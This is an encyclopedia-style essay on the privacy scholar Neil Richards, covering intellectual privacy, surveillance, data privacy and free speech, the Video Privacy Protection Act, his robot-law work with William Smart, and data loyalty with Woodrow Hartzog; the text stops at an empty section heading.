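# Neil M. Richards: privacy law scholar and robot law theorist

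## Career and the idea of intellectual privacy

Neil M. Richards is a legal scholar at Washington University in St. Louis who writes about privacy, free speech and the regulation of technologies that rely on personal data. His best-known idea is intellectual privacy, which is protection from surveillance or interference while people read, think and talk privately, so that they can form their own ideas. He and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Richards has also written about robots with the roboticist William Smart and testified to Congress on data and artificial intelligence.

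### Career

Richards is English by birth and studied in the United States, according to his faculty profile, WashU Law's *Neil Richards*. He took a BA in history at George Washington University in 1994, with an honors thesis on the US cavalry and technology. In 1997 he received a law degree and a master's in legal history from the University of Virginia. According to his curriculum vitae, Richards (2021), he clerked for Judge Paul Niemeyer of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit from August 1997, then for Chief Justice William Rehnquist at the Supreme Court from July 1998 to July 1999, a year that included President Clinton's impeachment trial. The CV also shows that after a teaching fellowship at the University of Alabama, he practiced privacy law and appellate litigation at Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering in Washington from 2000 to 2003.

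Richards joined the Washington University law faculty in July 2003, received tenure in 2008 and has held the Koch Distinguished Professorship since January 2019. He is its first holder, according to The Source's *Richards installed as inaugural Koch Distinguished Professor of Law*. The chair is named for Paul and Roger Koch, brothers who run a St. Louis real-estate company.

Sources disagree about his post at the university's Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law. Lawfare's *Neil Richards* describes him as its director, and his CV lists him as founding director from October 2016. The Cordell Institute's *Neil M. Richards, JD, MA* gives his current title as Faculty Co-Director. WashU Law's *Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law Expands Leadership Team* announced the appointment of the other faculty co-director, Dr. Richard Cote of the medical school. The institute began with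 a $5 million commitment from two alumni, Joseph and Yvonne Cordell, according to WashU Advancement's *Cordells Establish Institute to Address 21st-Century Health-Care Challenges*. It brings doctors and lawyers together to work out ethical and legal rules for health care that depends on patients' data, such as rules on who may see a genetic profile, and it now also works on information policy more generally.

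Richards also works as an expert witness. His most prominent case is Schrems II, Irish litigation named after Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaint about Facebook led to it. It concerned standard contractual clauses, the template contracts that companies used to send Europeans' data lawfully to the United States. His CV lists the Irish Government as the client, but the Data Protection Commission's *SCCs* specifies that Richards and the lawyer Andrew Serwin gave evidence on US law on behalf of the commission, the regulator that brought the case. Richards (2016), in *Expert Report of Professor Neil M. Richards*, surveyed American privacy law and the remedies open to EU citizens, emphasizing standing, the rule that people must show an injury before a federal court will hear them. The Irish court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2020 upheld the clauses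 but struck down Privacy Shield, a separate transatlantic arrangement. More recently, Richards was the privacy ombudsman in the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The Source's *Neil Richards* notes that he advised on how to handle customers' genetic data during the sale.

### Why being watched matters

Richards focuses on how people form ideas, while American free-speech law mostly concerns people who already have something to say. Before publishing an opinion, people have usually read about the subject, thought about it alone and tried out a half-formed version on a friend. If they suspect that someone is recording those activities, they will tend to keep to reading and conversation that nobody could hold against them. Some ideas then never form, and a law that protects only finished speech cannot protect them.

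In *Intellectual Privacy*, Richards (2008) placed freedom of thought at the center of a set of protections that also includes spatial privacy (a room or a home in which to think unobserved), the right to read, and the confidentiality of communications. He then applied the theory to four disputes over what he called intellectual records, arguing that each raised First Amendment issues that had gone unnoticed. In his account, free speech depends in part on intellectual privacy, whereas lawyers had long treated privacy as a limit on speech because the classic privacy suit is against a newspaper over gossip.

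In *The Puzzle of Brandeis, Privacy, and Speech* (2010), Richards argued that Louis Brandeis, co-author of the 1890 article that launched the American right to privacy, later largely gave up its theory that people could sue the press for publishing hurtful truths. *Intellectual Privacy* (2015) develops the same position at book length, arguing that when privacy and speech truly conflict, speech should almost always win, with narrow exceptions such as the publication of sex tapes. Richards considers such conflicts rare, because neither a peeping Tom nor a company that logs which pages a customer reads is engaged in public debate.

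In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) applied the theory to surveillance by the state and by others. He argued that people sense surveillance is bad but cannot explain why, and that courts therefore dismiss their cases. The Supreme Court had just done so in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, finding the claimants' belief that the government was monitoring them "too speculative" to give them standing. Richards took his definition of surveillance from the sociologist David Lyon, who describes it as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details for a purpose such as influence, management or protection.

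The article identifies two harms of surveillance. The familiar one is that it chills thought and reading. The article adds that surveillance gives the watcher power over the watched, even if the watched never change their habits. A government with a file on its critics can blackmail them, or selectively prosecute them for something unrelated to its original reason for watching. Companies gain a milder form of this power. Richards's example is Target, which inferred from purchases such as unscented lotion and magnesium supplements that customers were pregnant. Target wanted to know because new parents' shopping habits are unusually easy to change.

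Four principles for surveillance law follow:

- Public and private surveillance are parts of one problem, since data passes in both directions between companies and governments.
- Domestic surveillance programs whose very existence is secret are illegitimate.
- So is total surveillance, such as recording all internet activity without authorization; the state needs meaningful judicial process first.
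- Courts should recognize surveillance as a harm for purposes of standing.

Events have supported the first of these. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2026), Richards illustrated it with immigration agents in Minneapolis using facial recognition tools developed by private companies, and with Amazon's Ring doorbells, whose footage he said reaches law enforcement.

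Danielle Citron and David Gray, who had commented on the article at a Harvard symposium, replied in *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance* (2013). They share Richards's concern for personal and intellectual development but call intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" to organize policy. They want lawmakers to limit any technology capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, whatever it records. Their objection has force, because a log of someone's movements may expose them to blackmail even if it contains nothing they read or thought. Richards's second harm covers that case, and his third principle would restrict much of what Citron and Gray want restricted, but his argument for both rests more on power than on intellectual privacy.

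### What studies of chilling effects found

Weeks after the 2013 article, a natural experiment allowed researchers to test whether people read differently when watched. In June of that year, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the disclosures.

In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014 and tested for a change at June 2013. He chose the articles using a keyword list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by about 20 percent, and their rising trend turned downward. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google Trends figures for 282 search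 terms in eleven countries, after asking raters how likely each term was to get a person into trouble. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly two percentage points. These were the main terms affected in the United States, while searches on personally sensitive matters also dropped in other countries.

Both studies measured changes in behavior, which is better evidence than asking people how they feel about surveillance. But they measured totals and did not follow individuals. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, although Penney used other groups of articles to check for that. The gap between 20 percent and two points suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the subject and the measure.

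In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of about 250 participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked all of them how willing they were to comment on a Facebook post about air strikes on the Islamic State. The reminder discouraged some participants from commenting, mainly those who thought surveillance was justified and believed their own view was unpopular. This fits Richards's worry about unconventional opinions fairly well, but the experiment measured willingness to speak, not to read or think.

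So Richards is right about the first step in his argument, that some people avoid some material when they learn that the state may be watching. The studies do not test his further claim that a watched population ends up with more conventional beliefs. They also provide little evidence about the effects of tracking by advertisers, which most people have lived with for years without any comparable revelation.

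### Is a privacy law a speech restriction?

A rule that stops a company from selling customer records stops it from passing on true information. Eugene Volokh (2000), in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, argued that this makes such rules constitutionally suspect. On his analysis, a person's right to control information about themselves is a right to have the government stop others from speaking about them. He accepted that courts may enforce contracts, such as a merchant's promise of confidentiality. But he found no existing First Amendment doctrine that would permit broad privacy rules, and he feared that any new exception would soon be used to justify other kinds of censorship.

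Jane Bambauer's *Is Data Speech?* (2014) extended the challenge from disclosing data to collecting it. She argued that the First Amendment protects the creation of knowledge, and that lawmakers worry about data because someone may learn something from it. In her view, a law written to prevent that learning should have to pass First Amendment scrutiny.

In *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment* (2005), Richards argued that the law regulates flows of information all the time without anyone treating the rules as censorship, as in insider-trading law and lawyers' duties to their clients. He sorted privacy rules into those on collection, use, disclosure and direct marketing, and argued that ordinary First Amendment doctrine could uphold consumer protections in each group. He also compared the issue to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers'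 working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Judges used that freedom against economic regulation for a generation afterwards. Richards argued that giving data companies a constitutional freedom of information would repeat the mistake.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the hard case for Richards. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records and their use in marketing. The majority said that creating and disseminating information is speech for First Amendment purposes, which is close to the premise that Volokh's and Bambauer's arguments need. Richards, who had consulted for state attorneys general in the litigation over such laws, replied in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015). He argued that Vermont lost because its law singled out drug marketers and their message while leaving the same data open to many others.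 The Court itself contrasted the statute with a more coherent policy, citing the federal medical-privacy law as an example. Richards also argued that if all data were speech, nearly every economic regulation in a digital economy would be open to constitutional attack.

Richards has the stronger argument about consequences, and his reading of *Sorrell* is fair, but it is not the only fair one. Any company can still rely on the sentence about creating and disseminating information. His theory is also awkwardly similar to Bambauer's, because both protect the stage before speech, when someone is gathering material and working out what to think. Richards protects the reader at this stage, and Bambauer would extend the same protection to whoever is studying the reader. To resist her, he has to say why a company's analysis of its customers is commerce and not inquiry. That is easy enough to argue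 about an advertising network, but harder to argue about a researcher or a journalist with the same database.

### Big data and the papers with Jonathan King

If the Constitution leaves room for data privacy law, there is still the matter of what the law should require. Richards took this up with Jonathan H. King, a cloud-computing executive, when "big data" was the common name for mining very large datasets for predictions. Their short essay *Three Paradoxes of Big Data* (2013) picks out three places where the enthusiasts' promises and the practice diverge:

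- **Transparency.** Big data promises to make the world more visible, but its operators collect private information while keeping their own methods behind legal and commercial secrecy.
- **Identity.** It sets out to identify people, and in doing so threatens their ability to decide who they are. A system that predicts what someone will want to read or buy also steers them toward it.
- **Power.** Its promoters describe a tool that will transform society for everyone, while the largest gains in power go to the governments and companies that hold the data.

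*Big Data Ethics* (2014) proposes principles in response. Privacy should mean rules about how information moves, so that a fact can stay private after someone else learns it. Shared information can remain confidential, as it does between patient and doctor. Institutions should be open about how they use data to make decisions. People should keep the ability to define themselves, which Richards and King thought large-scale prediction could weaken.

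The second principle, on confidentiality, has the most legal significance. American law has often treated information as no longer private once it is first disclosed, and some company holds almost all digital data from the moment it exists. *Privacy's Other Path*, which Richards wrote with Daniel Solove in 2007, had already examined the neglected law of confidentiality. The identity principle extends intellectual privacy from surveillance to prediction, but it is much less exact. King and Richards do not offer a test that regulators could use to decide when a recommendation has become an intrusion on someone's identity.

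### The Video Privacy Protection Act

The US Video Privacy Protection Act already treats a record of what somebody watched as confidential. In 1987 President Reagan nominated Robert Bork, a federal appeals judge, to the Supreme Court. A video-store clerk gave a *Washington City Paper* reporter a list of 146 films that Bork had rented, and the paper published an article about them on the eve of his confirmation hearings (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Senate rejected Bork for other reasons, but the disclosure outraged members of both parties, and Congress passed the Act in 1988.

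The act bars video providers from disclosing, without consent, what a customer watched, and customers can sue for at least $2,500 each. It restricts the store but not the newspaper, and Richards would draw the line between a duty of confidentiality and censorship in the same place. Congress amended the act in 2012 to make it easier for customers to consent online to sharing their viewing, a change that EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope* (2026) calls the "Netflix Amendment". Richards was wary of that trend. *The Perils of Social Reading* (2013) argues that sharing what one reads or watches should be a conscious choice each time and never automatic.

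*Salazar v. Paramount Global* tests how far the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) reaches online. Michael Salazar signed up for a newsletter from 247Sports.com, a college-sports site that Paramount owned, and watched videos there. Balls & Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) describes how the pages carried a Facebook tracking pixel, code that reports a visitor's activity to Facebook. Salazar sued in 2022. The act protects a "consumer", meaning someone who rents, buys or subscribes to "goods or services from a video tape service provider". Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the dispute is over whether those words cover everything such a provider offers or only its audiovisual products. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Salazar because he had subscribed to a newsletter rather than an audiovisual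 product. The D.C. Circuit reads the act the same way, while the Second and Seventh Circuits have accepted the wider reading.

Two days after the Supreme Court heard argument on October 14, 2026, Richards discussed the act with the university's news service (Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). He said its basic idea is that "we are entitled to intellectual privacy when we watch videos", and that Congress deliberately wrote it to outlast the videotape. He wants it to cover people who watch free videos online. He also called regulating surveillance-based advertising the "single best thing" that could be done for the ordinary internet user's privacy. He would accept ads matched to a page's content, or targeted ads that users have chosen to receive.

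Paramount answers that the wider reading would turn a law about video rental into an "unworkable internet-privacy regime" and flood the courts with claims, according to Law360's *Paramount Urges High Court To Limit Video Privacy Lawsuits*. At the argument, Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that the company could simply get consent or stop selling people's private information. He replied that some sites would put everything behind a paywall instead. This is a real drawback of Richards's position, though advertising without tracking would reduce it.

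After the hearing, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected Salazar's side to do well, but Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* reported that several justices seemed hesitant to read the act broadly. No report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. Even a win for Salazar would protect only video. Richards pointed out to Schoenherr that articles, podcasts, audiobooks and music would remain outside the act, although his theory began with reading.

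## How the law should think about robots: the work with William Smart

While writing about surveillance, Richards worked with William Smart, a roboticist then at Washington University, on how lawmakers should understand robots. Smart presented their ideas in April 2012 at the first We Robot conference in Miami, which the internet-law scholar Michael Froomkin organized so that lawyers and engineers could start on the subject early. According to Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart told the audience that robots were "always going to be tools" and was wary of thinking of even an autonomous robot as more than a very fancy hammer.

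The pair circulated a draft paper in 2013. The final version, *How should the law think about robots?* by Richards and Smart (2016), is the opening chapter of *Robot Law*, which Froomkin edited with the law professors Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr. The chapter defines a robot, surveys what robots can do, draws a lesson from internet law and warns against the metaphor that robots are like people. In *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, Smart and Richards (2015) made their case to engineers, because lawmakers would rely on engineers' descriptions of their machines.

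### The definition and the forecast

Richards and Smart define a robot as a constructed system that displays both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. A machine has physical agency if it acts on the world around it, and mental agency if it appears to choose what to do. A remote-controlled car is not a robot under this definition because its operator makes the choices, and a chess program is not one because it moves nothing. The definition does not depend on shape, so a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a sofa is as much a robot as an android is.

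Herbert Burkert, a former adviser to the European Commission on internet regulation, reviewed the draft in 2014 for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work. He wrote that Richards and Smart's examples ranged from robot vacuum cleaners and assembly-line machines to Google's self-driving cars, for which Nevada had made rules in 2011. Richards and Smart expected robots to take on many purposes, gain autonomy and move from the laboratory into daily life. This matters legally because a factory robot does one job among trained workers, whereas a general-purpose robot at home will be around children and visitors, and its owner will use it for jobs its designer never tested.

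### Why the metaphor matters

Lawyers usually deal with a new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers, and the comparison can decide the case. The chapter's example is wiretapping under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines without entering his property. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, and Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the wires outside a house were no more part of it than the highways they ran along. In dissent, Justice Brandeis compared a private call to a sealed letter. The Court did not reverse its position until *Katz v. United States* (1967), when it held that the amendment protected a man whose calls the FBI had recorded from outside a public phone booth.

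The same contest recurred with email. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, writes that the US Justice Department argued, with mixed success, that an email is like a postcard, which anyone handling it can read, rather than a letter. He also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of crime in an imaginary city. Of those who read that crime was a wild beast, 74 percent recommended more enforcement and the rest social reform. Of those who read that it was a virus, 56 percent chose enforcement. The effect is large for a small change of wording, though the participants were not judges, who hear from two sides and must give reasons.

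Regulators had begun to choose metaphors for robots when Calo wrote. The Federal Aviation Administration classified drones as aircraft, which severely limited their use for deliveries. The Food and Drug Administration compared surgical robots to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery and so approved them faster. Incident reports later showed that the robots could go wrong in ways that keyhole surgery generally does not.

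The surgical case is awkward for Richards and Smart, because the regulator's mistake, if it was one, was to treat a robot as a familiar tool. "Tool" is a metaphor too, and a scalpel and a self-driving car have little in common beyond having owners and makers. Burkert admired the paper, but he made a related complaint in his review. He noted that it did not discuss any legal problem in detail or even list the likely ones, so a reader learns to beware of metaphors without learning which to use when. Richards and Smart could answer that they deliberately addressed metaphors before legal problems, because lawyers had settled on metaphors for the internet first and discovered the consequences later. They could also defend "tool" as the metaphor that does the least damage when it is wrong, since it keeps a person or company answerable. The surgical case suggests that regulators also need to ask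 how closely a new tool resembles the old one.

### The Android Fallacy

Richards and Smart use the term "Android Fallacy" for the mistake of treating robots as if they were people. It includes the belief that a human-looking robot differs in some legally important way from one that looks like a box. Engineers encourage the mistake. Richards and Smart observe, in a draft passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, that even researchers call cameras "eyes" and describe robots as "scared" of obstacles.

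In their draft, Richards and Smart describe a robot as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. But it never receives exactly the same input twice. At the Miami conference, Smart pointed out that sensors pick up differences people miss, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the light. Someone who watches a robot turn left on Monday and right on Tuesday, in what looks like the same corridor, cannot see the cause and may conclude that the robot changed its mind. A robot that can change its mind also seems able to take the blame for what it does. Jotwell's reviewer highlighted this consequence, writing that the more human a robot seems, the more readily people will credit it with free will, and the more responsibility will shift away from its designers.

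In *Robot Law*, Sousa e Silva (2016) recounts the chapter's illustration of a driverless car whose control system can be either a concealed box of electronics or an android chauffeur at the wheel. Suppose both versions run the same software, and in low evening sun both fail to detect a cyclist, brake late and break the cyclist's leg. With the box, the cyclist's lawyer will ask whether the product was defective, whether the maker tested it in low sun, and whether another sensor would have prevented the crash. With the android, jurors may ask whether the chauffeur was careless, and may see the maker as something like a driving school whose former pupil had an accident. But the android cannot be careless in any sense that the box is not, so the cyclist should recover from the same company on the same evidence in both cases.

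Under Richards and Smart's rule of legislating for function and not form, a robot's shape can still matter where it affects performance. If the android's arms turn the wheel more slowly than a motor in the steering column would, a court should examine that design choice.

Evidence on whether people shift blame in this way is limited. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, cites a Stanford experiment in which people carried out tasks through robots. The more human-like the robot, the more they shared blame with it for failure and praise for success. This is close to the effect Richards and Smart feared, but in operators rather than jurors. Calo also suggests that makers of surgical robots might ask hospitals not to give the machines names or genders, so that patients are less likely to sue the maker first. If so, human features could draw attention to the manufacturer instead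 of away from it.

American judges may also be prone to the opposite mistake. Calo searched summaries of court decisions for the word "robot" and found judges using it for something that looks like a person but has no discretion. They compare an unconvincing witness to a robot, or insist that a trial judge is not one. He considers this view outdated, since robots can now behave in ways that nobody programmed step by step. But the cases concern people, so they do not show how the same judges would react to an android in the courtroom.

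### Can a tool have mental agency?

Richards and Smart define robots partly by their mental agency but insist that robots are tools. The word "displays" in the definition mostly reconciles these claims, because it requires only that a robot behave as if it were choosing. Richards and Smart accept that robots do this but deny that a will lies behind the behavior. They acknowledge in the draft that mental agency is part of their definition and say that legislators must remember what causes it.

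Richards and Smart's definition depends on how a machine appears to an observer, which is an odd basis for laws that are supposed to ignore appearances. The best reply is that the observer is judging conduct, such as finding a route without instructions, and not whether the machine has a face. Calo avoids the problem by defining a robot only by what it does, which is to sense its surroundings, process what it senses and act on the world. He also prefers "emergence", by which he means unpredictably useful behavior, to "autonomy", because, like Richards and Smart, he sees little gain in pretending that robots have intentions.

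Their appeal to determinism is weaker. Many current AI systems choose among possible outputs partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. An engineer who recorded the random numbers could usually replay the result, but Richards and Smart don't need this defense, because unpredictability doesn't give a machine free will any more than it gives dice free will. Determinism also doesn't help an injured person, because courts ask whether someone should have foreseen the harm, and even the designers of a fully deterministic machine can fail to predict what it will do.

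### When nobody foresaw the harm

Suppose an owner tells a household robot to deliver a package, and the robot finds a route nobody anticipated and badly injures a neighbor. The owner did not order that route, and the programmers wrote only a method for learning routes. Criminal liability would usually depend on what the defendant intended or knew. Liability under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, would depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Calo notes that foreseeability matters even under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. An injured person could therefore have no one to recover compensation from.

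Robots also complicate *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a traditional doctrine that helps victims by letting a court infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The victim must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. In Calo's example, several robots help to diagnose and treat a hospital patient. The hospital, the manufacturers and various programmers might each have some control, and perhaps none has exclusive control.

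Contributors to *Robot Law* disagreed about how serious this is, according to Sousa e Silva's review. F. Patrick Hubbard thought existing American law could cope. He expected manufacturers to bear more liability as people stopped doing dangerous jobs such as driving, and he thought robots could record the data needed to prove what went wrong. Curtis Karnow thought foreseeability would be very hard to apply to machines that learn for themselves. He proposed giving robots "common sense", the general knowledge that most people in a culture share, to make them easier to predict.

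In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, lists the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer, operating-system designer and programmers as possible defendants. Proving intent or negligence against any of them may be difficult, while liability without fault could stifle a young industry. Calo considers several solutions, including insurance, a minor criminal offense for deploying a machine that later causes a specific harm, and a federal robotics commission to advise courts and agencies.

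The tool metaphor is of some use here because it keeps the robot itself off Balkin's list, and Balkin agrees that for now the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings. But the metaphor does not settle how to divide them. A hammer's owner chooses every blow, so the law of hammers offers little guidance on a machine that is directed by its owner, updated by its maker and learns from its surroundings. Richards and Smart could reply that companies that profit from releasing an unpredictable product should pay for the unexpected harm it causes. That policy is reasonable, but it rests on ideas of fairness and insurance that are not part of their argument about metaphors.

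### People who treat robots as more than tools

Calo's main disagreement with Richards and Smart is about how people react to robots. He cites work by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, whose subjects neither thought of personified robots as alive nor treated them as objects. Soldiers have taken risks for their robots, and one soldier in Iraq ran fifty meters under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. American law compensates people injured while rescuing other people, but not while rescuing possessions, including pets. Calo asks whether that rule is fair when a manufacturer could predict that people would become attached to its robots. He thinks the law may need a category between person and object.

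Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab argued in *Robot Law* for considering legal protection for social robots, partly because abusing them might encourage cruelty to people. Barfield, Weng and Pagallo, in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, also hold that expressive, humanoid robots are beginning to pose unique challenges for courts. If they are right, Richards and Smart were too quick to dismiss the difference between a robot that looks human and one that looks like a box.

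Richards and Smart could reply that a law can take account of people's feelings without attributing any to the machine. A court could compensate the soldier because the maker designed something that people would foreseeably risk their lives for. A legislature could forbid a company to use a robot's friendly face to extract secrets from its owner. In both cases the law protects a human being and holds a company responsible. This reply works well, but it requires them to concede that a robot's form can matter legally because it changes how people behave. The Android Fallacy is then a mistake about what robots are, and lawmakers may still need rules for how robots look.

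Balkin objects to "essential qualities" in response to Calo, who organizes his article around three: physical embodiment, emergence and people's tendency to treat robots socially. Balkin argues that what seems essential about a technology depends on how people are using it. Thirty years earlier, people might have said the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. Balkin expects people to substitute robots for humans or animals in some roles but not others. In a summary of his essay, Stanford CIS describes people treating the same robot as a person for some purposes and an object for others.

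The point also applies to any attempt to settle permanently what a robot is, including Richards and Smart's. They could accept it with little difficulty, because they too were concerned with how people understand machines, and could offer their definition as a working one. But their view of robots as tools would then also be provisional. A care home, for example, might reasonably treat a robot as equipment when buying it and as something closer to a pet when deciding whether to take it away from a resident.

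*Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) is the most direct challenge to the tool view. Tony Prescott, a researcher at Sheffield Robotics and a director of a company that develops companion robots, was responding to principles issued by the EPSRC, a British research council, which had called robots "just tools". He accepts that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but he objects to the principles' inference that all robots must be just tools.

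Prescott separates what robots are from how people see them. People may form real attachments to a machine with no inner life, and making its mechanical nature obvious may not prevent this. In a 1944 experiment, viewers saw intentions even in simple shapes moving on a screen. It would be more troubling if people treated a machine as a tool although it could suffer. Nobody would notice the harm, and calling the machine a "tool" would help to hide it.

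The warning against the Android Fallacy is compatible with much of this. If a robot's looks are poor evidence that it has a mind, they are also poor evidence that it lacks one, and a suffering box would deserve the same concern as a suffering android. But Smart and Richards also warned engineers against thinking of robots as "anything other than" deterministic machines, however sophisticated, which goes further than their legal argument requires. A manufacturer can be liable for a robot's actions whether or not the robot has experiences, much as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite.

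### Should a robot be a legal person?

Making a robot a legal person would be the furthest step away from the view of robots as tools. *Robots' Legal Personality* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2017) explains the appeal of doing so. If manufacturers cannot fully foresee what a learning machine will do, a self-driving car might itself be liable for an accident. It might then need to be able to own property and make contracts.

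Weng and Pagallo (2024), in *I, Robot?*, connect the question of legal personality for robots to the Android Fallacy. They argue that fiction has distorted much of the debate by leading people to expect true AI to have a human-level mind in a human-shaped body. Without that expectation, the case for legal personality becomes more practical. The law already treats corporations as persons, though they don't resemble human beings. A robot with its own insurance fund could pay victims promptly, without a long dispute over which programmer was at fault.

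This version does not commit the Android Fallacy, so Richards and Smart would need a different answer to it. They could base one on their concern for designers' responsibility. A robot owns nothing unless someone gives it money. If that fund is too small, the maker has limited its own liability cheaply, and if it is large enough, compulsory insurance would have done the same job without a new legal person. Calo sees a further problem if machines are also given human rights. A program that claimed the right to reproduce could copy itself indefinitely, and every copy could claim a vote.

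### Tools in an age of AI agents

Smart said "always" in 2012, but the 2013 draft is more cautious and says that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools". By late 2026 AI agents can work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing the steps themselves. The word "tool" now fits less well with how people use these systems, because a user who sets a goal and returns the next day has delegated the work. The legal part of the forecast has held up better.

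The definition has aged less well. Software with no body has rapidly become more autonomous, and Richards and Smart's definition excludes much of it by requiring physical agency. Balkin's choice not to separate robots sharply from AI agents now looks better, since a program can ruin someone financially without moving anything. Even in 2010, trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a sudden stock-market crash. Richards and Smart's argument about responsibility still applies easily to software, however, because it does not depend on a robot having a body.

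In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held the airline liable for what was on its website. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

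Both outcomes match what Richards and Smart wanted for robots. But the California law still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a company that cannot blame its agent can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Juries will have to decide how much a company should have foreseen about a system it sold for its ability to work unsupervised.

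## From trust to a duty of data loyalty: the work with Woodrow Hartzog

Richards has worked with Woodrow Hartzog on what companies owe to the people whose data they hold. Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University and a fellow of the Cordell Institute, studies how the design of technology affects privacy. In joint articles from 2016 onward, they developed a proposal for a duty of data loyalty. It would bar a company from using people's data or designing its services against the interests of those who trust it.

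### The case against notice and choice

The United States has no general national privacy law. Under its default approach, known as notice and choice, a company may use data as it likes if it discloses the use and the customer nominally agrees. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this approach largely by punishing deception, so a company risks more by breaking its privacy policy than by writing one that protects customers poorly.

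In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) argued that clearer notices would not solve the problem. Nobody has time to read every policy, and people who face too many choices end up accepting the defaults. The company also designs the screen where they choose, and it seldom offers the option they may want most, such as no tracking for advertising. Nor does individual consent protect other people, since a company can use what it learns from some customers to influence others.

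Some manipulation hardly involves personal data. Richards and Hartzog mention buttons that shame people into accepting an offer ("no thanks, I hate free stuff!") and free games that, once players have invested time in them, become tedious until the players pay. They consider Europe's General Data Protection Regulation much stronger than American law, but they criticize both for regulating the processing of data more than the treatment of people.

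### From confidentiality to trust

Richards had already explored an alternative in *Privacy's Other Path* (Solove and Richards 2007), which contrasted the American and English legal traditions. American privacy law developed around a person's claims against strangers, above all the press. English courts developed the law of confidence, which binds someone who accepts information on the understanding that they will keep it to themselves. The English approach suits the internet better in one respect, because it still applies after customers have handed over their data.

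Confidentiality mainly restricts disclosure, but a company can exploit a customer's data without disclosing it. In *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law* (2016), Richards and Hartzog therefore made trust the broader aim. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. They wanted privacy rules to make that willingness reasonable, whereas many existing rules only set the procedure for extracting data.

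In *Privacy's Trust Gap* (2017), Richards and Hartzog named four foundations of trust: honesty about data practices, discretion in using data, protection of data against outsiders, and loyalty, which they treated as the overriding one. The article reviews Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation*, which advises people to confuse those who watch them, for example by swapping phone SIM cards with friends or burying real searches among irrelevant ones. Richards and Hartzog call this "second-best" privacy and would rather change the law. They argue that obfuscation leaves the weakest party to protect itself, often still requires trustworthy software designers and accomplices, and spreads further distrust. Brunton and Nissenbaum had presented obfuscation as only one tool among several, and people can use it without waiting for Congress to act.

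### Privacy and power

Richards set out the general theory behind this work in *Why Privacy Matters* (Oxford University Press), which his articles with Hartzog date to either 2021 or 2022. The book defines privacy as the degree to which human information is neither known nor used. This definition makes privacy a matter of degree, which fits the view in *Big Data Ethics* that a shared fact can still be private.

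Richards says privacy serves three values: identity, since people need room to work out who they are; freedom, which includes intellectual privacy; and protection, especially of consumers against companies that know far more about them than they know about the companies. His central claim is that information is power, a point he had made about surveillance in 2013. Privacy rules therefore distribute power, and declaring privacy dead does not remove the need to decide what they should be.

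Richards's definition of privacy does not identify which uses of information are wrong. A doctor who consults a patient's record reduces the patient's privacy, as does an insurer looking for a reason to refuse a claim. A duty of loyalty distinguishes the two uses by whose interests they serve.

### What loyalty requires

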